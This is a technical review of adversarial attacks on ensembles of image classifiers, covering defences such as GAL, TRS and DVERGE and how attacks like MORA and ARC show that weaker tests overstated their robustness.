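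Kariyappa and Qureshi designed GAL against black-box attackers and tested it only against them, so every white-box figure for GAL comes from other researchers' tests. They generated adversarial examples on one five-member ensemble and tested them on another with the same architecture. With ResNet-20 members at ε = 0.03, the most successful of five attacks left 50.0% accuracy with GAL and 8.6% without it. GAL also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 88.9% to 84.0%.

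PARL, the method of Alam and colleagues, extends the idea to the inside of the network. For each pair of members and each chosen layer, it adds up the layer's outputs, takes the gradient of that sum with respect to the input, and computes the cosine between the two members' gradients. The training loss is

γ₁ · (sum of the members' cross-entropies) + γ₂ · (sum of these cosines over all pairs and layers)

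averaged over the training images, with γ₁ = 1 and γ₂ = 0.5. Alam and colleagues applied the penalty to the first seven convolutional layers. They reasoned that the final gradient depends on the earlier layers, so differences there should carry through. Nothing in the loss guarantees it, since the later layers are free to bring the final gradients back into line, and those are the ones an attacker uses.

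Alam and colleagues' white-box test used three ResNet-20 members and ran PGD for 50 steps from each of ten random starts. They plotted the results as curves and described PARL as "marginally better" than ADP, GAL and DVERGE on CIFAR-10. They used only 1,000 test images, so the lead may be partly due to chance. They called PARL's white-box robustness "still quite low" and explained that diversity reduces the ensemble's vulnerability without eliminating it. PARL's lead was clearer in black-box tests, where it kept 15.65% accuracy against transferred PGD examples at ε = 0.07, compared with 9.68% for DVERGE.

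The PARL ensemble decides by majority vote, which has no useful gradient. Alam and colleagues also don't explain which smooth output their attacks took gradients from instead, and a poor choice would have weakened the attacks.

### TRS: why gradients also need to be smooth

The gradients of two members may be perpendicular at the original image and nearly parallel a short distance away. TRS, or transferability reduced smooth training, therefore also limits how large the gradients can become nearby. For each pair of members, it adds

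λₐ · |cos(g₁, g₂)| + λ_b · max over ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ δ of ( ‖g₁(x′)‖₂ + ‖g₂(x′)‖₂ )

The absolute value makes perpendicular gradients the ideal, whereas GAL rewards opposite ones. *TRS* treats opposite gradients as a fault because the two members would contradict each other. The maximum resembles the inner step of adversarial training. Six PGD steps search near each training image for the point where the gradients are largest, and training then reduces them there.

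A theorem supports this design. It bounds the probability P that a change of L2 length at most ε moves two members from the correct class to the same chosen wrong class:

P ≤ (ξ₁ + ξ₂) / ( ℓ − εB · (1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε² )

ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the members' average losses on unaltered images, and ℓ is the smallest loss that either member assigns to the chosen wrong class on such an image. B is the largest gradient length, S is the largest cosine between the members' gradients, and β limits how quickly a gradient can change as the image changes. The bound holds only if the denominator is positive.

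In an example with made-up values, the bound depends more on how fast the gradients change (β) than on how closely they align (S). Let ξ₁ = ξ₂ = 0.05, ℓ = 4, εB = 1 and βε² = 0.2. Parallel gradients (S = 1) give a bound of 5.6%, and perpendicular ones (S = 0) lower it only to 4.8%. If the gradients change faster, so that βε² = 1.5, the bound for perpendicular gradients rises to 12.6%. For a network with very large β, the denominator is negative and the theorem guarantees no protection.

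The experiments agree with the theorem. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01, under 50-step PGD with five random starts, the full method kept 50.5% accuracy, while the cosine term alone kept 0.0%. A version that reduced gradients only at the training images, without searching nearby, kept 15.7%. These results are strong evidence that separating the gradients gives very little protection against a white-box attacker unless the members are also smooth.

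TRS kept 15.1% accuracy at ε = 0.02. Its results under APGD with the DLR loss were almost the same, 50.2% and 15.1% at the two budgets, so these figures do not depend on one attack algorithm. Training was slow, at about 1,292 seconds per epoch compared with 350 for DVERGE and 33 for ADP on the same hardware, and accuracy on unaltered images was only 86.7%.

### DVERGE: training on the other members' weaknesses

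DVERGE looks for the misleading features that each member has learned and trains the other members to ignore them. The trainer picks two images at random, for example a ship and a car. Starting from the ship, it changes the pixels within a budget until one of member j's hidden layers responds much as it does to the car. Member j is now likely to see a car, but a person would still see a ship. The trainer then teaches every other member to call the altered image a ship. With x_s for the ship, y_s for its label and x′ⱼ for the altered image, the loss for member i is

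Σ over j ≠ i of −log pᵢ(y_s), computed at x′ⱼ

DVERGE is close to adversarial training, except that each member learns from examples made against the other members instead of against itself. The DVERGE paper reports that training a three-member ensemble took 10.5 hours with DVERGE, 11.5 hours with adversarial training, and 1.0 hour with no defense. DVERGE's main advantage over adversarial training is its clean accuracy, which was 91.3% compared with 77.2%.

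DVERGE tested ensembles of three, five and eight ResNet-20 members on CIFAR-10, at perturbation budgets (ε) from 0.01 to 0.07. At ε = 0.01, white-box accuracy rose from 37.4% with three members to 47.7% with five and 56.5% with eight. At ε = 0.03, it fell to 2.2%, 5.2% and 10.7%, respectively.

Their other experiments cast doubt on the link between transfer and white-box robustness. When they increased the budget used in training from 0.05 to 0.07, the five-member ensemble's robustness to transferred examples rose from 57.2% to 66.5% at ε = 0.03, but its white-box accuracy at ε = 0.01 fell from 48.9% to 42.3%. The eight-member ensemble showed the same pattern. The designers suspected that some pairs of members were still vulnerable to examples made for each other. In the five-member ensemble trained at 0.07, one member misclassified 79% of the examples made for another.

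A comparison of layers supports the same conclusion. Training on features from the network's deeper layers reduced transfer between members, but training on the early layers gave higher white-box accuracy, 39.3% at ε = 0.01 compared with 33.5% for the output layer. Training on the early layers seems to have made each member more robust individually, which apparently mattered more against a white-box attacker than keeping the members different.

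The designers also checked whether their attack had converged. Raising the number of PGD steps from 50 to 1,000 lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points, so they concluded that it had. To save time, they used only one random start for this check. The three-member ensemble's accuracy was 41.5% after 1,000 steps, compared with 37.4% in the main test, which used more starts. The main figure averages three separately trained ensembles, so the extra starts may not explain the whole difference. Still, another start can find more errors even when more steps no longer improve the attack.

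### Ensembles of adversarially trained members

Designers can also make the members robust before combining them, or train the whole ensemble against attacks. Alam and colleagues cite an early example, *Strength in Numbers* (2018), in which Grefenstette and colleagues found that adversarially training two networks as one ensemble gave more robustness than adversarially training a single network or training two separately and combining them.

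Bui and colleagues combined adversarial training with control over how the ensemble's members fail. Each member trains on clean images, on adversarial examples made against itself, and on those made against the other members. If a member classifies another's adversarial example correctly, training reinforces the correct answer, and if not, training pushes the member towards giving every class the same probability. A soft weight, equal to the probability the member gives the true class, sets the balance between these two objectives.

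Training a member to be uncertain can help the ensemble. Suppose one of two members gives the true class a probability of 0.5 and spreads the rest evenly over nine wrong classes. If the other member gives 0.9 to one wrong class, that class averages about 0.48 and the true class about 0.26, so the ensemble is wrong. If the other member instead gives 0.1 to every class, the true class averages 0.30 and each wrong class about 0.08, so the ensemble is right.

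Deng and Mu's method, from *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, improves an existing ensemble defence by training the ensemble further on examples that make its combined prediction wrong. The method distributes these examples among the members.

DVERGE's designers made the most useful comparison between diversity and adversarial training, because they put both through the same white-box test. These are percentages of CIFAR-10 images classified correctly by three-member ensembles:

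| Training | No attack | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 93.9 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DVERGE | 91.3 | 37.4 | 10.2 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Adversarial training | 77.2 | 69.1 | 59.2 | 48.2 | 26.1 | 9.5 |
| Both | 81.4 | 71.4 | 59.1 | 44.1 | 19.8 | 5.5 |

Adversarial training performs far better than DVERGE at every perturbation budget above zero. Adding DVERGE to it raises accuracy on unaltered images and at ε = 0.01, makes no difference at 0.02, and lowers accuracy from 0.03 upwards. Diversity training therefore looks most useful for recovering some of the accuracy lost through adversarial training, and only when the perturbations are small.

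### How much the white-box tests differed

The tests of these five defences used similar networks and the same dataset, but they were not equally demanding. The table lists the main iterative attacks used on CIFAR-10. The accuracy columns give results under PGD, with three-member ensembles for ADP and DVERGE.

| Defence | Members | White-box attack | Budgets | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
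| ADP | 3 or 5 ResNet-20 | PGD, 10 steps of ε/10 | 0.01 and 0.02 | 48.4% | 30.4% |
| GAL | 5, several architectures | none | none | none | none |
| DVERGE | 3, 5 or 8 ResNet-20 | PGD, 50 steps, several starts | 0.01–0.07 | 37.4% | 10.2% |
| TRS | ResNet-20 | PGD, 50 steps of ε/5, 5 starts; also APGD | 0.01 and 0.02 | 50.5% | 15.1% |
| PARL | 3 ResNet-20, majority vote | PGD, 50 steps of ε/5, 10 starts | 0.01–0.07 | plotted only | plotted only |

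The ADP test was by far the easiest. Ten steps of ε/10 can move a pixel by at most ε, so an attack that starts from the original image reaches the edge of the budget only if the gradient keeps the same sign at every step. A single reversed step leaves the pixel at 0.8ε. PGD starts from a random point, so a pixel that begins at the edge opposite the attack's target can at best return to its original value. Fifty steps of ε/5 allow ten times as much movement, enough to cross the whole permitted range five times.

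The ADP and DVERGE papers both attacked an undefended ensemble of three ResNet-20s at ε = 0.01. The ensemble kept 23.4% accuracy in the ADP test but only 1.1% in the DVERGE test. Differences in how the networks were trained may account for some of the gap, but the ADP test's weaker attack more likely explains most of it. ADP's gain over the undefended ensemble was 25.0 points in its own test but only 8.2 in the DVERGE test, where it scored 9.3%.

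Even on the same trained ensembles, the choice of attack can change which defence looks best. *TRS* includes these results for CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.02:

| Defence | FGSM, one step | PGD, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| DVERGE | 63.8% | 10.5% |
| ADP | 58.8% | 0.1% |
| TRS with the cosine term alone | 56.1% | 0.0% |
| TRS | 44.2% | 15.1% |
| GAL | 19.2% | 0.6% |

TRS scores nearly 20 points below DVERGE under FGSM but ranks first under PGD. *TRS* attributes this to DVERGE protecting mainly along the direction of the gradient, the only one FGSM tries, while a smoother ensemble resists changes in many directions. ADP and the cosine term alone fell the most, keeping more than half of their accuracy under FGSM and almost none under PGD. Both would have appeared to work if their designers had published only the one-step FGSM results.

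## Why general attacks overstate the robustness of ensembles

PGD and AutoAttack treat an ensemble as one large network. They compute a loss from the combined output and follow its gradient back to the pixels. Yu and colleagues found that this gradient can be a poor guide because, when the ensemble averages probabilities, very confident members contribute almost nothing to it. The members' gradients can also cancel when they point in different directions, as GAL and TRS train them to do.

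### How averaging hides confident members

Take an ensemble of three members and only two classes. Each member's margin m is its logit for the true class minus its logit for the other class, and the sigmoid function turns the margin into the probability of the true class:

σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)

The ensemble is right as long as the average of the three probabilities, p̄, is above 0.5. The gradient of that average is

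∇p̄ = ⅓ [ σ′(m₁)∇m₁ + σ′(m₂)∇m₂ + σ′(m₃)∇m₃ ]

where the slope σ′(m) = σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) is the change in probability per unit of margin. The slope therefore acts as each member's weight in the gradient, and it is largest for undecided members.

Suppose the margins are 10, 10 and 1. The probabilities are then 0.99995, 0.99995 and 0.73, with an average of 0.91. The slope is about 0.00005 for each of the first two members and 0.2 for the third, so the third has over 4,000 times the weight of either other member. This does little harm at this stage, because the third member is the closest to an error.

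Once the attack has fooled the third member, it keeps pushing that member's margin down instead of turning to the two confident ones. At a margin of −5, the third member gives the true class a probability below 0.01, and the ensemble's average is still 0.67. Reducing that probability to zero would leave the average at 0.67, so to fool the ensemble the attack must bring one of the confident members' margins from 10 down to about zero. But the third member's slope is 0.0066, still about 150 times that of each confident member. PGD uses only the sign of the combined gradient at each pixel, and the third member determines that sign unless the other two members' margin gradients there add up to about 150 times its own. The confident members' combined slope would not match the third member's until its margin had fallen to about −9.3.

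The confident members in this example may still be easy to mislead. A margin of 10 may fall quickly when the pixels change in the right direction, but the gradient contains almost no information about that direction. This is gradient masking, and the combining rule causes it even if each member has usable gradients on its own.

Changing the loss doesn't solve the problem. With two classes, every loss computed from the averaged probability gives the same direction, because its gradient with respect to the pixels is computed from the same three slopes. With more classes the directions can differ, but the gradients still pass through each member's softmax. AutoAttack's DLR loss corrects for the overall scale of the ensemble's output, but not for differences in confidence between the members.

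*Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes a related fault that single networks can have. The margin is the difference between two logits, and if one has a much larger gradient, it almost entirely determines the attack's direction. An attack that explored the two parts of the margin separately lowered measured robustness by more than 2 points on six defended networks, compared with the best older attack on each.

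### How members' gradients cancel

Suppose an ensemble has two members and an image has two pixels. The gradient of the first member's loss is (1, −0.9) and that of the second is (−0.9, 1), so brightening either pixel raises one member's loss and lowers the other's. The gradients sum to (0.1, 0.1), so an attack on the summed loss brightens both pixels, and each member's loss rises at a rate of 0.1. An attack on the first member alone would brighten the first pixel and darken the second, raising that member's loss at a rate of 1.9, which is 19 times as fast.

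Let both members start with a margin of 0.02 and let the budget be 0.03. If the margins are linear in the pixels, they change as follows:

| Change to the two pixels | First member | Second member | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| +0.03, +0.03 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.034 |
| +0.03, −0.03 | −0.037 | 0.077 | 0.040 |

An ensemble that sums these logits is robust here, because no change within the budget brings the sum below 0.034. PGD reaches that minimum, so slow progress is not evidence that an attack has failed. In a linear ensemble with summed logits, conflicting gradients protect the model.

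This no longer holds when the members are curved. Suppose the second member's margin levels off at 0.03 instead of rising to 0.077. The change in the last row then gives a sum of −0.037 + 0.03 = −0.007, and the ensemble misclassifies the image. PGD from the original image still goes to the other corner, because the gradients at the start are the same as in the linear case. A random start would work about a third of the time, when it landed where the second member's margin had already levelled off, but the odds would be lower for an image of 3,072 numbers.

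Curvature is also why *TRS* promotes smoothness as well as gradient separation. Without smoothness, two members' decision boundaries can be arbitrarily close together yet perpendicular almost everywhere.

Under some combining rules, an attacker can also succeed even though the members' gradients conflict. Suppose three members vote, again with margins of 0.02. The first two both have the gradient (1, −0.9), and the third has (−2, 1.8). The three gradients sum to zero, so an attack on the summed loss has no direction to follow. Yet a change of (+0.03, −0.03) lowers the first two margins to −0.037 and raises the third to 0.134, so the ensemble misclassifies the input by two votes to one, an error the attack misses. If the ensemble summed logits instead of voting, the zero gradient would be accurate, because the total margin would stay at 0.06 whatever the attacker did.

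Researchers face the same conflict in transfer attacks, where they craft an image on several known networks and hope that it also misleads an unknown one. *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2023) handles opposing gradients by giving more weight to members whose adversarial examples also fool the others, and by filtering out the parts of the gradient that conflict between members. This suits a search for a weakness common to many networks. In a white-box test of one ensemble, it could discard the most useful direction, since in both examples above the attack succeeds by helping one member and hurting the rest.

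### MORA: choosing which members to push

Yu and colleagues designed MORA (model-reweighing attack) to deal with both problems. Like PGD, it increases a loss in repeated steps within the budget, but it assigns its own weights to the members' gradients instead of using the weights that follow from the combining rule. It replaces plain cross-entropy on the combined output with a mixed loss. It also normalizes the logits, which limits how much a member's confidence affects the size of its gradient. A multi-target version repeats the search for several wrong classes.

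The example with margins of 10, 10 and 1 shows why an attack needs more than one of these changes. One simple normalization divides each member's logits by the size of its margin. All three margins become 1 and all three slopes become 0.2, so the confident members influence the attack again. But once the third member is wrong, its normalized margin is −1, where the slope is also 0.2. The attack would still devote a third of each step to a member it no longer needs to change. Reducing that member's weight lets the attack use the whole step on the other two. In the two-pixel example, giving all the weight to the first member would lead directly to the change (+0.03, −0.03).

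Rescaling a member's logits also changes that member's influence on the averaged probability, so the rescaled ensemble can make different predictions from the deployed one. An attack may use the rescaled ensemble to choose its direction, but the tester has to check the resulting image on the deployed ensemble.

### What the re-test found

The re-test covered ensembles of three, five and eight ResNet-20 members on CIFAR-10. The eight-member GAL and DVERGE ensembles with averaged probabilities had looked about equally robust at ε = 0.01. For GAL, the share of images still classified correctly fell as follows:

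| Test of eight-member GAL | Accuracy at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|
| listed as self-reported | 56.31% |
| PGD | 53.39% |
| AutoAttack | 37.46% |
| MORA, multi-target | 27.44% |

PGD overstated robust accuracy by at least 26 percentage points, and AutoAttack by at least 10. On a test set of 10,000 images, about 1,000 would have counted as robust under AutoAttack even though MORA found a harmful change for them. It isn't clear whose test the first row refers to, because GAL's designers published no white-box results.

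Eight-member DVERGE fell only from 59.63% to 55.57%. Its lead over GAL grew from about 3 points to 28, so the weaker tests had hidden a very large difference between the two defences. Subtracting a fixed amount from every published result would not have revealed this difference. A 10-point correction, for example, would have been too large for DVERGE and much too small for GAL.

The difference between GAL and DVERGE fits their training goals. GAL separates the members' gradients at the original image but does nothing to make any single member robust, so its ensembles should be strongly affected by gradient cancellation that disappears a short distance away. DVERGE trains each member on altered images, which makes each one somewhat robust by itself. The robustness of DVERGE ensembles can still be hard to measure, as the gap between PGD and AutoAttack on the three-member version showed.

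Part of GAL's drop in accuracy from PGD to MORA comes from general improvements to the search. The 53.39% under PGD already reflects a shrinking step size and momentum, since the main PGD figures match that stage of Yu and colleagues' step-by-step comparison, not plain PGD. The next improvement, stopping at the first success, never lowered accuracy by more than 5.65 points. That leaves at least 20 of the 26 points to be explained by the weights, the mixed loss, the normalized logits and the extra targets.

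Extra targets are unlikely to explain most of those 20 points. AutoAttack already targets all nine wrong classes with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, and it still fell 10 points short of MORA. For eight-member DVERGE, however, the whole drop of about 4 points is smaller than the largest effect of early stopping, so reweighting the members may have contributed little or nothing.

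### The combining rule changes the measurement

Summing logits removes the first problem. The combined margin is m₁ + m₂ + m₃, so its gradient is ∇m₁ + ∇m₂ + ∇m₃, and a member with a margin of 10 counts as much as one with a margin of 1. The attack can also make progress by pushing an already wrong member further. With margins of 10, 10 and 1, the ensemble fails if the third member's margin falls below −20, whereas under averaged probabilities the third member alone could not make it fail.

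Summing logits thus tends to make an ensemble easier to attack and its gradient more informative, but it doesn't guarantee a reliable measurement. Cancellation is still a problem, as are ordinary search problems such as choosing the step size, which made a 19-point difference on a GAL ensemble with summed logits.

Yu and colleagues replaced the votes with a steep softmax, which makes the problem of vanishing gradients worse. If the softmax multiplies every margin by 10, a member with a margin of 1 gets the slope that a member with a margin of 10 would otherwise have, about 0.00005. A member then contributes much to the gradient only if it is already close to changing its vote.

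The effect is clearest on three-member ensembles that combine DVERGE with adversarial training. At ε = 0.03, Yu and colleagues measured these accuracies:

| Combining rule | General attack | MORA | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| averaged probabilities | 45.09% | 42.65% | 2.44 points |
| votes | 59.13% | 38.24% | 20.89 points |

Voting appeared 14 points more robust than averaging under the general attack, but it was more than 4 points less robust under MORA. It appeared better entirely because the general attack missed adversarial examples that MORA found.

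The result for averaged probabilities is more trustworthy than most in this field. DVERGE had reported 44.1% for ensembles trained in the same way and attacked at the same budget, within 1.5 points of MORA's figure. Adversarially trained networks usually have smaller margins than ordinary ones, so averaging their probabilities hides less from an attack, and each member has to resist attacks on its own. A general attack can therefore measure the robustness of such an ensemble fairly well, as long as the ensemble doesn't combine its members' predictions by voting.

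Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models*, had already found that the usual attack on voting ensembles was too weak. That attack crafts an image against the sum of the members' logits, then tries it on the real vote. The most successful of the alternatives they built targets the weakest member. At each step, if the vote is still correct, the attack considers only the members that still predict the true class, picks the one that gives that class the lowest probability, and takes a small step against that member alone. The next step may target a different member. This avoids both pushing members that are already wrong and averaging conflicting gradients.

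They applied both approaches to voting ensembles of three adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of about 0.03. Some members were trained with Mądry and colleagues' original method, and others with one of two later variants, TRADES or MART. The underlying attack was AutoAttack with only its two APGD parts.

| Members | Attack on summed logits | Attack on weakest member | Difference |
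|---|---|---|---|
| three TRADES | 58.85% | 54.90% | 3.95 |
| two TRADES, one Mądry | 64.95% | 56.03% | 8.92 |
| one of each | 65.22% | 57.32% | 7.90 |

The weaker attack overstated the robustness of the mixed ensembles by about twice as much as that of the uniform ensemble, so it also exaggerated the benefit of mixing. Replacing three TRADES networks with one of each type appeared to add 6.4 points under the weaker attack but added only 2.4 under the stronger one.

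A more refined search algorithm can do worse against a stand-in. On the ensemble with one network of each type, basic PGD against the summed logits left 63.18% accuracy, slightly less than AutoAttack did. FAB left 77.05% against the summed logits, compared with 59.63% against the weakest member. This is likely because FAB, which looks for the smallest harmful change, stops just across the stand-in's decision boundary, where most of the votes may still be correct. PGD uses all its steps, so it incidentally changes more votes.

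Devvrit and colleagues concluded that voting is the better rule for such ensembles. With one network of each type, voting kept 57.4% accuracy, compared with 51.9% for summed logits. Yu and colleagues found the reverse for most of the defences they attacked. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of members. When Devvrit and colleagues tested each network separately on images crafted against the summed logits, the one trained with the original method was right on only 48.8%, while the other two were right on about 66%. A weak member can do more damage to a sum of logits than to a vote, where it counts only once. Among networks of nearly equal robustness, voting had a smaller advantage, with 59.2% accuracy against 57.9%.

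Part of voting's lead of one to five points may also come from a weaker attack. The attack on the summed logits can follow an exact gradient, whereas the attack on the votes is a heuristic that makes one locally sensible choice at a time. MORA took 21 points from a voting ensemble that had survived an earlier test, so the lead isn't secure until someone has attacked the votes as effectively as the logits.

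### Ensembles that pick one member at random

Some defences keep several networks and pick one at random for each input. The tester then measures expected accuracy. If two of three equally likely networks classify an altered image correctly, the expected accuracy on that image is two thirds.

Under this rule, concentrating on one member is especially effective. In the two-pixel example with two equally likely members, the change (+0.03, −0.03) misleads the first member and lowers the expected accuracy from 100% to 50%. An attack on the averaged loss instead chooses (+0.03, +0.03), which misleads neither member and leaves the expected accuracy at 100%.

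Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, call an attack consistent if it always finds a harmful change when one exists within the budget and every member classifies the original image correctly. They proved that PGD on the averaged loss isn't consistent, even for linear members. When the members are linear, the gradient of that loss is a weighted sum of their weight vectors, so each step is the same step PGD would take against a single classifier with those combined weights. That classifier may not resemble any member of the ensemble.

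The ARC attack goes through the members one at a time, starting with those the ensemble uses most often. For each member, it estimates the distance to the nearest decision boundary by treating the network as linear around the current image. It then adds a step towards that boundary, large enough to make this member misclassify the image if the budget allows, and keeps the new image only if the expected accuracy hasn't risen. ARC is provably consistent for linear members with two classes. For deep networks, it repeats the process in small steps, without that guarantee.

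The main test used a randomized pair of networks, the second trained on adversarial examples made against the first. With two ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, PGD on the averaged loss left 61.10% accuracy and ARC left 40.71%. A single adversarially trained ResNet-20 kept 45.66% under PGD. The pair was therefore 15 points more accurate than the single network when attacked with PGD, but 5 points less accurate when attacked with ARC. The order changed in the same way for all five architectures tested. However, the single network was attacked only with PGD, so its 45.66% may also be somewhat too high.

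The choice of attack also affected the design of the defence. Under PGD, the best policy was to use the first network about 90% of the time. Under ARC, the best policy was to use the first network every time, which means having no ensemble.

More search effort made PGD slightly weaker. Measured accuracy was 61.10% when the attack started from the original image, 62.80% from a random start and 62.95% with ten random restarts. Restarts can't raise measured accuracy when the tester keeps every successful image, but here the attack kept the image with the highest averaged loss, which can mislead fewer members than an image with a lower averaged loss.

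Dbouk and Shanbhag also re-tested DVERGE, using three pretrained members and picking one at random for each prediction. Each member correctly classified about 87% of the examples made against the others, but almost none of those made against itself. Attacking only one member should therefore leave about 58% accuracy, the average of 0, 87 and 87. At 8/255, PGD on the averaged loss left 43.36% and ARC left 14.88%. Although examples made against one member rarely transferred, ARC evidently found images that misled at least two members at once in most cases. This is the closest thing to an independent check on Yu and colleagues' results. It confirms that general attacks can badly overstate the robustness of ensembles with low transfer between members, but the two sets of figures aren't comparable because the ensembles combine their members differently.

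Researchers have since improved both the general attack and the fitted ones. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) describes a stronger PGD that averages the members' probabilities before computing the loss, instead of averaging their losses. Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre (2025), in *Lattice Climber Attack*, set out two properties that an attack on a randomized ensemble should have, effectiveness and maximality, and showed that no existing attack has both. Their new attack has guarantees only for linear members and two classes, the same setting as ARC's.

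### How far the evidence reaches

The MORA results come from small networks, mostly ResNet-20s, tested only under the L∞ norm. Larger members or an L2 budget could give a larger or smaller search gap. The measurements also come from the people who proposed MORA, who had a reason to want older attacks to look weak. If they ran AutoAttack badly, MORA's measured advantage over it is too large, but every adversarial image MORA found is still a failure of the defence.

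A successful attack counts only if the altered image stays within the perturbation budget. An earlier version of *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), by Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr, had a bug that made the changes ten times larger than allowed. The defence combines the outputs of several layers of one network, computed from noisy copies of the image at different resolutions. The corrected attack still lowered its accuracy at 8/255 from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. Zhang et al. attribute the higher earlier figures to severe gradient masking caused by the defence's randomness and its way of combining outputs. Unlike GAL and DVERGE, this ensemble has no separately trained members, but here too the combining step made the gradients misleading.

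These differences between attacks are much smaller on well-tested single networks. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) compared one strong attack with a suite of 17 on the top-ranked CIFAR-10 defences, and the measured robustness differed by less than 1 point. All 17 could miss the same weaknesses, so the agreement doesn't prove that the measurements are accurate, but the difference is still far smaller than the 26 points between PGD and MORA on eight-member GAL.

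No attack on ensembles is likely to close the search gap completely. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) notes that an attack on the average of several classifiers can be arbitrarily ineffective. It also proves that finding the best attack is NP-hard when the number of classifiers grows with the size of the input, even if all of them are linear and there are only two classes. NP-hard means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the problem grows. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) reaches the same conclusion for randomized mixtures of linear classifiers. The attacker needs one direction that harms as many members as possible, and the hard part is choosing which members to give up on. An eight-member ensemble has 255 possible groups of members to target, few enough to try them all on a small sample of images, but the 22-member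 ensemble in *ATHENA* has more than four million.

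## Attacks fitted to one defence

PGD, MORA and ARC all have full access to the ensembles they attack, but MORA and ARC find errors that PGD misses. Access is what the attacker may know about a defence, and fit is how much of that knowledge the attack uses. An attacker who knows every weight and computes exact gradients can still use a loss that the defence has made useless.

White-box testing can look weaker than it is if a badly chosen attack is mistaken for a lack of access. Mahmood, van Dijk and colleagues (2020) warn in *Beware the Black-Box* that robustness to white-box attacks does not guarantee robustness to black-box ones, because gradient masking can stop an attack that follows gradients without stopping one that only queries the model. This is true of the white-box attacks researchers usually run, but a tester with full access can also run black-box attacks. If a defence survives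 PGD and then fails against a query-based attack, the tester had enough access to find the weakness but used an attack that didn't suit the defence.

### Static and adaptive attackers

Warren He and colleagues distinguished two kinds of white-box attacker in *Adversarial Example Defenses*. A static attacker knows the network but ignores any defence around it and runs existing methods unchanged. An adaptive attacker also knows the defence and changes the attack to suit it.

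Warren He and colleagues used adaptive attacks to test whether several weak defences add up to a strong one. One of their three cases was feature squeezing, which classifies an image as it is, with fewer colours, and after smoothing, and rejects it if the three outputs differ too much. Its designers had reported 99.74% detection accuracy on MNIST against static attackers. He and colleagues included the smoothing in the model they attacked. Colour reduction has no useful gradient, so they left it out of the gradient calculation but applied it when checking whether an image got past the detector. They found an undetected adversarial example for every image they tried.

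Another case combined a general classifier with specialists that each know only some of the classes, and the last combined three detectors that other researchers had designed separately. He and colleagues measured the average L2 distance needed to defeat each combination:

| Combined defence | Dataset | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 4.76 |
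| feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.601 |
| generalist and specialists | MNIST | 1.38 | 2.50 |
| three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

The combinations made the attacker change the image 1.6 to 3.4 times as much. On CIFAR-10 the change was still very small. A distance of 0.18, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers of an image, changes each by less than one brightness level. He and colleagues also describe the MNIST distances as small, which is harder to accept, since 4.76 is equivalent to changing all 784 pixels by 0.17.

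Transfer partly explains why the combination failed. Images that evaded the detector that reads the network's inner layers also evaded the other two in 51% and 92% of cases. But images made against a detector based on density estimates evaded the others only about a fifth of the time. The attack on all three did not need transfer, because it searched against the whole system. It treated "adversarial" as an eleventh class, whose score rose if any detector flagged the image, and then searched for an image that the network put in an ordinary wrong class.

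These tests used at most 100 images per dataset, and most of the combined parts were detectors or filters. They are good evidence that a white-box test must include the defence, but only indirect evidence about methods such as DVERGE, which train networks to differ from each other.

### The error-correcting-code ensemble

By 2020, nearly every new defence paper included some kind of adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially lowered the measured accuracy of all of them. They found that defenders often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without considering how to adapt it to their own.

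Three of the thirteen were ensembles. Verma and Swami's (2019) ensemble uses error-correcting codes, which let a receiver recover a message even if some of its digits arrive wrong. Each class has a codeword of zeros and ones, and each member learns to predict one digit. The ensemble chooses the class whose codeword is closest to the members' outputs. If any two codewords differ in at least three digits, an attacker who flips one digit can't change the answer. Each member divides the classes into two groups differently, which should make adversarial examples less likely to transfer between members.

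Verma and Swami reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. Tramèr and colleagues read the code and found that each member's raw score passed through a sigmoid, which turned it into a number between 0 and 1, then a logarithm, a softmax, and another logarithm in the cross-entropy loss. This chain of operations is numerically unstable. If a member's raw score is 20, its sigmoid output differs from 1 by about 2 × 10⁻⁹. 32-bit arithmetic rounds the output to 1, and the gradient through that member becomes exactly zero.

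Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoids and the first logarithm from the model they attacked and replaced the cross-entropy with the Carlini-Wagner loss, which cut accuracy to below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes, restarted five times per class, and kept any success from the 100 steps of each run. This took up to 4,500 iterations per image and cut accuracy to below 5%. The better-fitted loss thus accounts for at least 37 points of the fall, and the extra search for fewer than 20.

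The original paper reported nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5, which was already a sign that something was wrong. Verma and Swami took the decline in accuracy as the budget grew to be evidence of "genuine robustness to adversarial attack". But pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every test image into the same grey square by setting all its pixels to 0.5. A deterministic classifier gives that square one label, and the ten classes are equally common, so true robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 cannot exceed 10%. At least about three quarters of the reported accuracy was therefore search gap. Finding the grey square takes no gradients or computation, so an attack that did so much worse must have been failing badly, and the decline in accuracy showed only that it did better with a larger budget.

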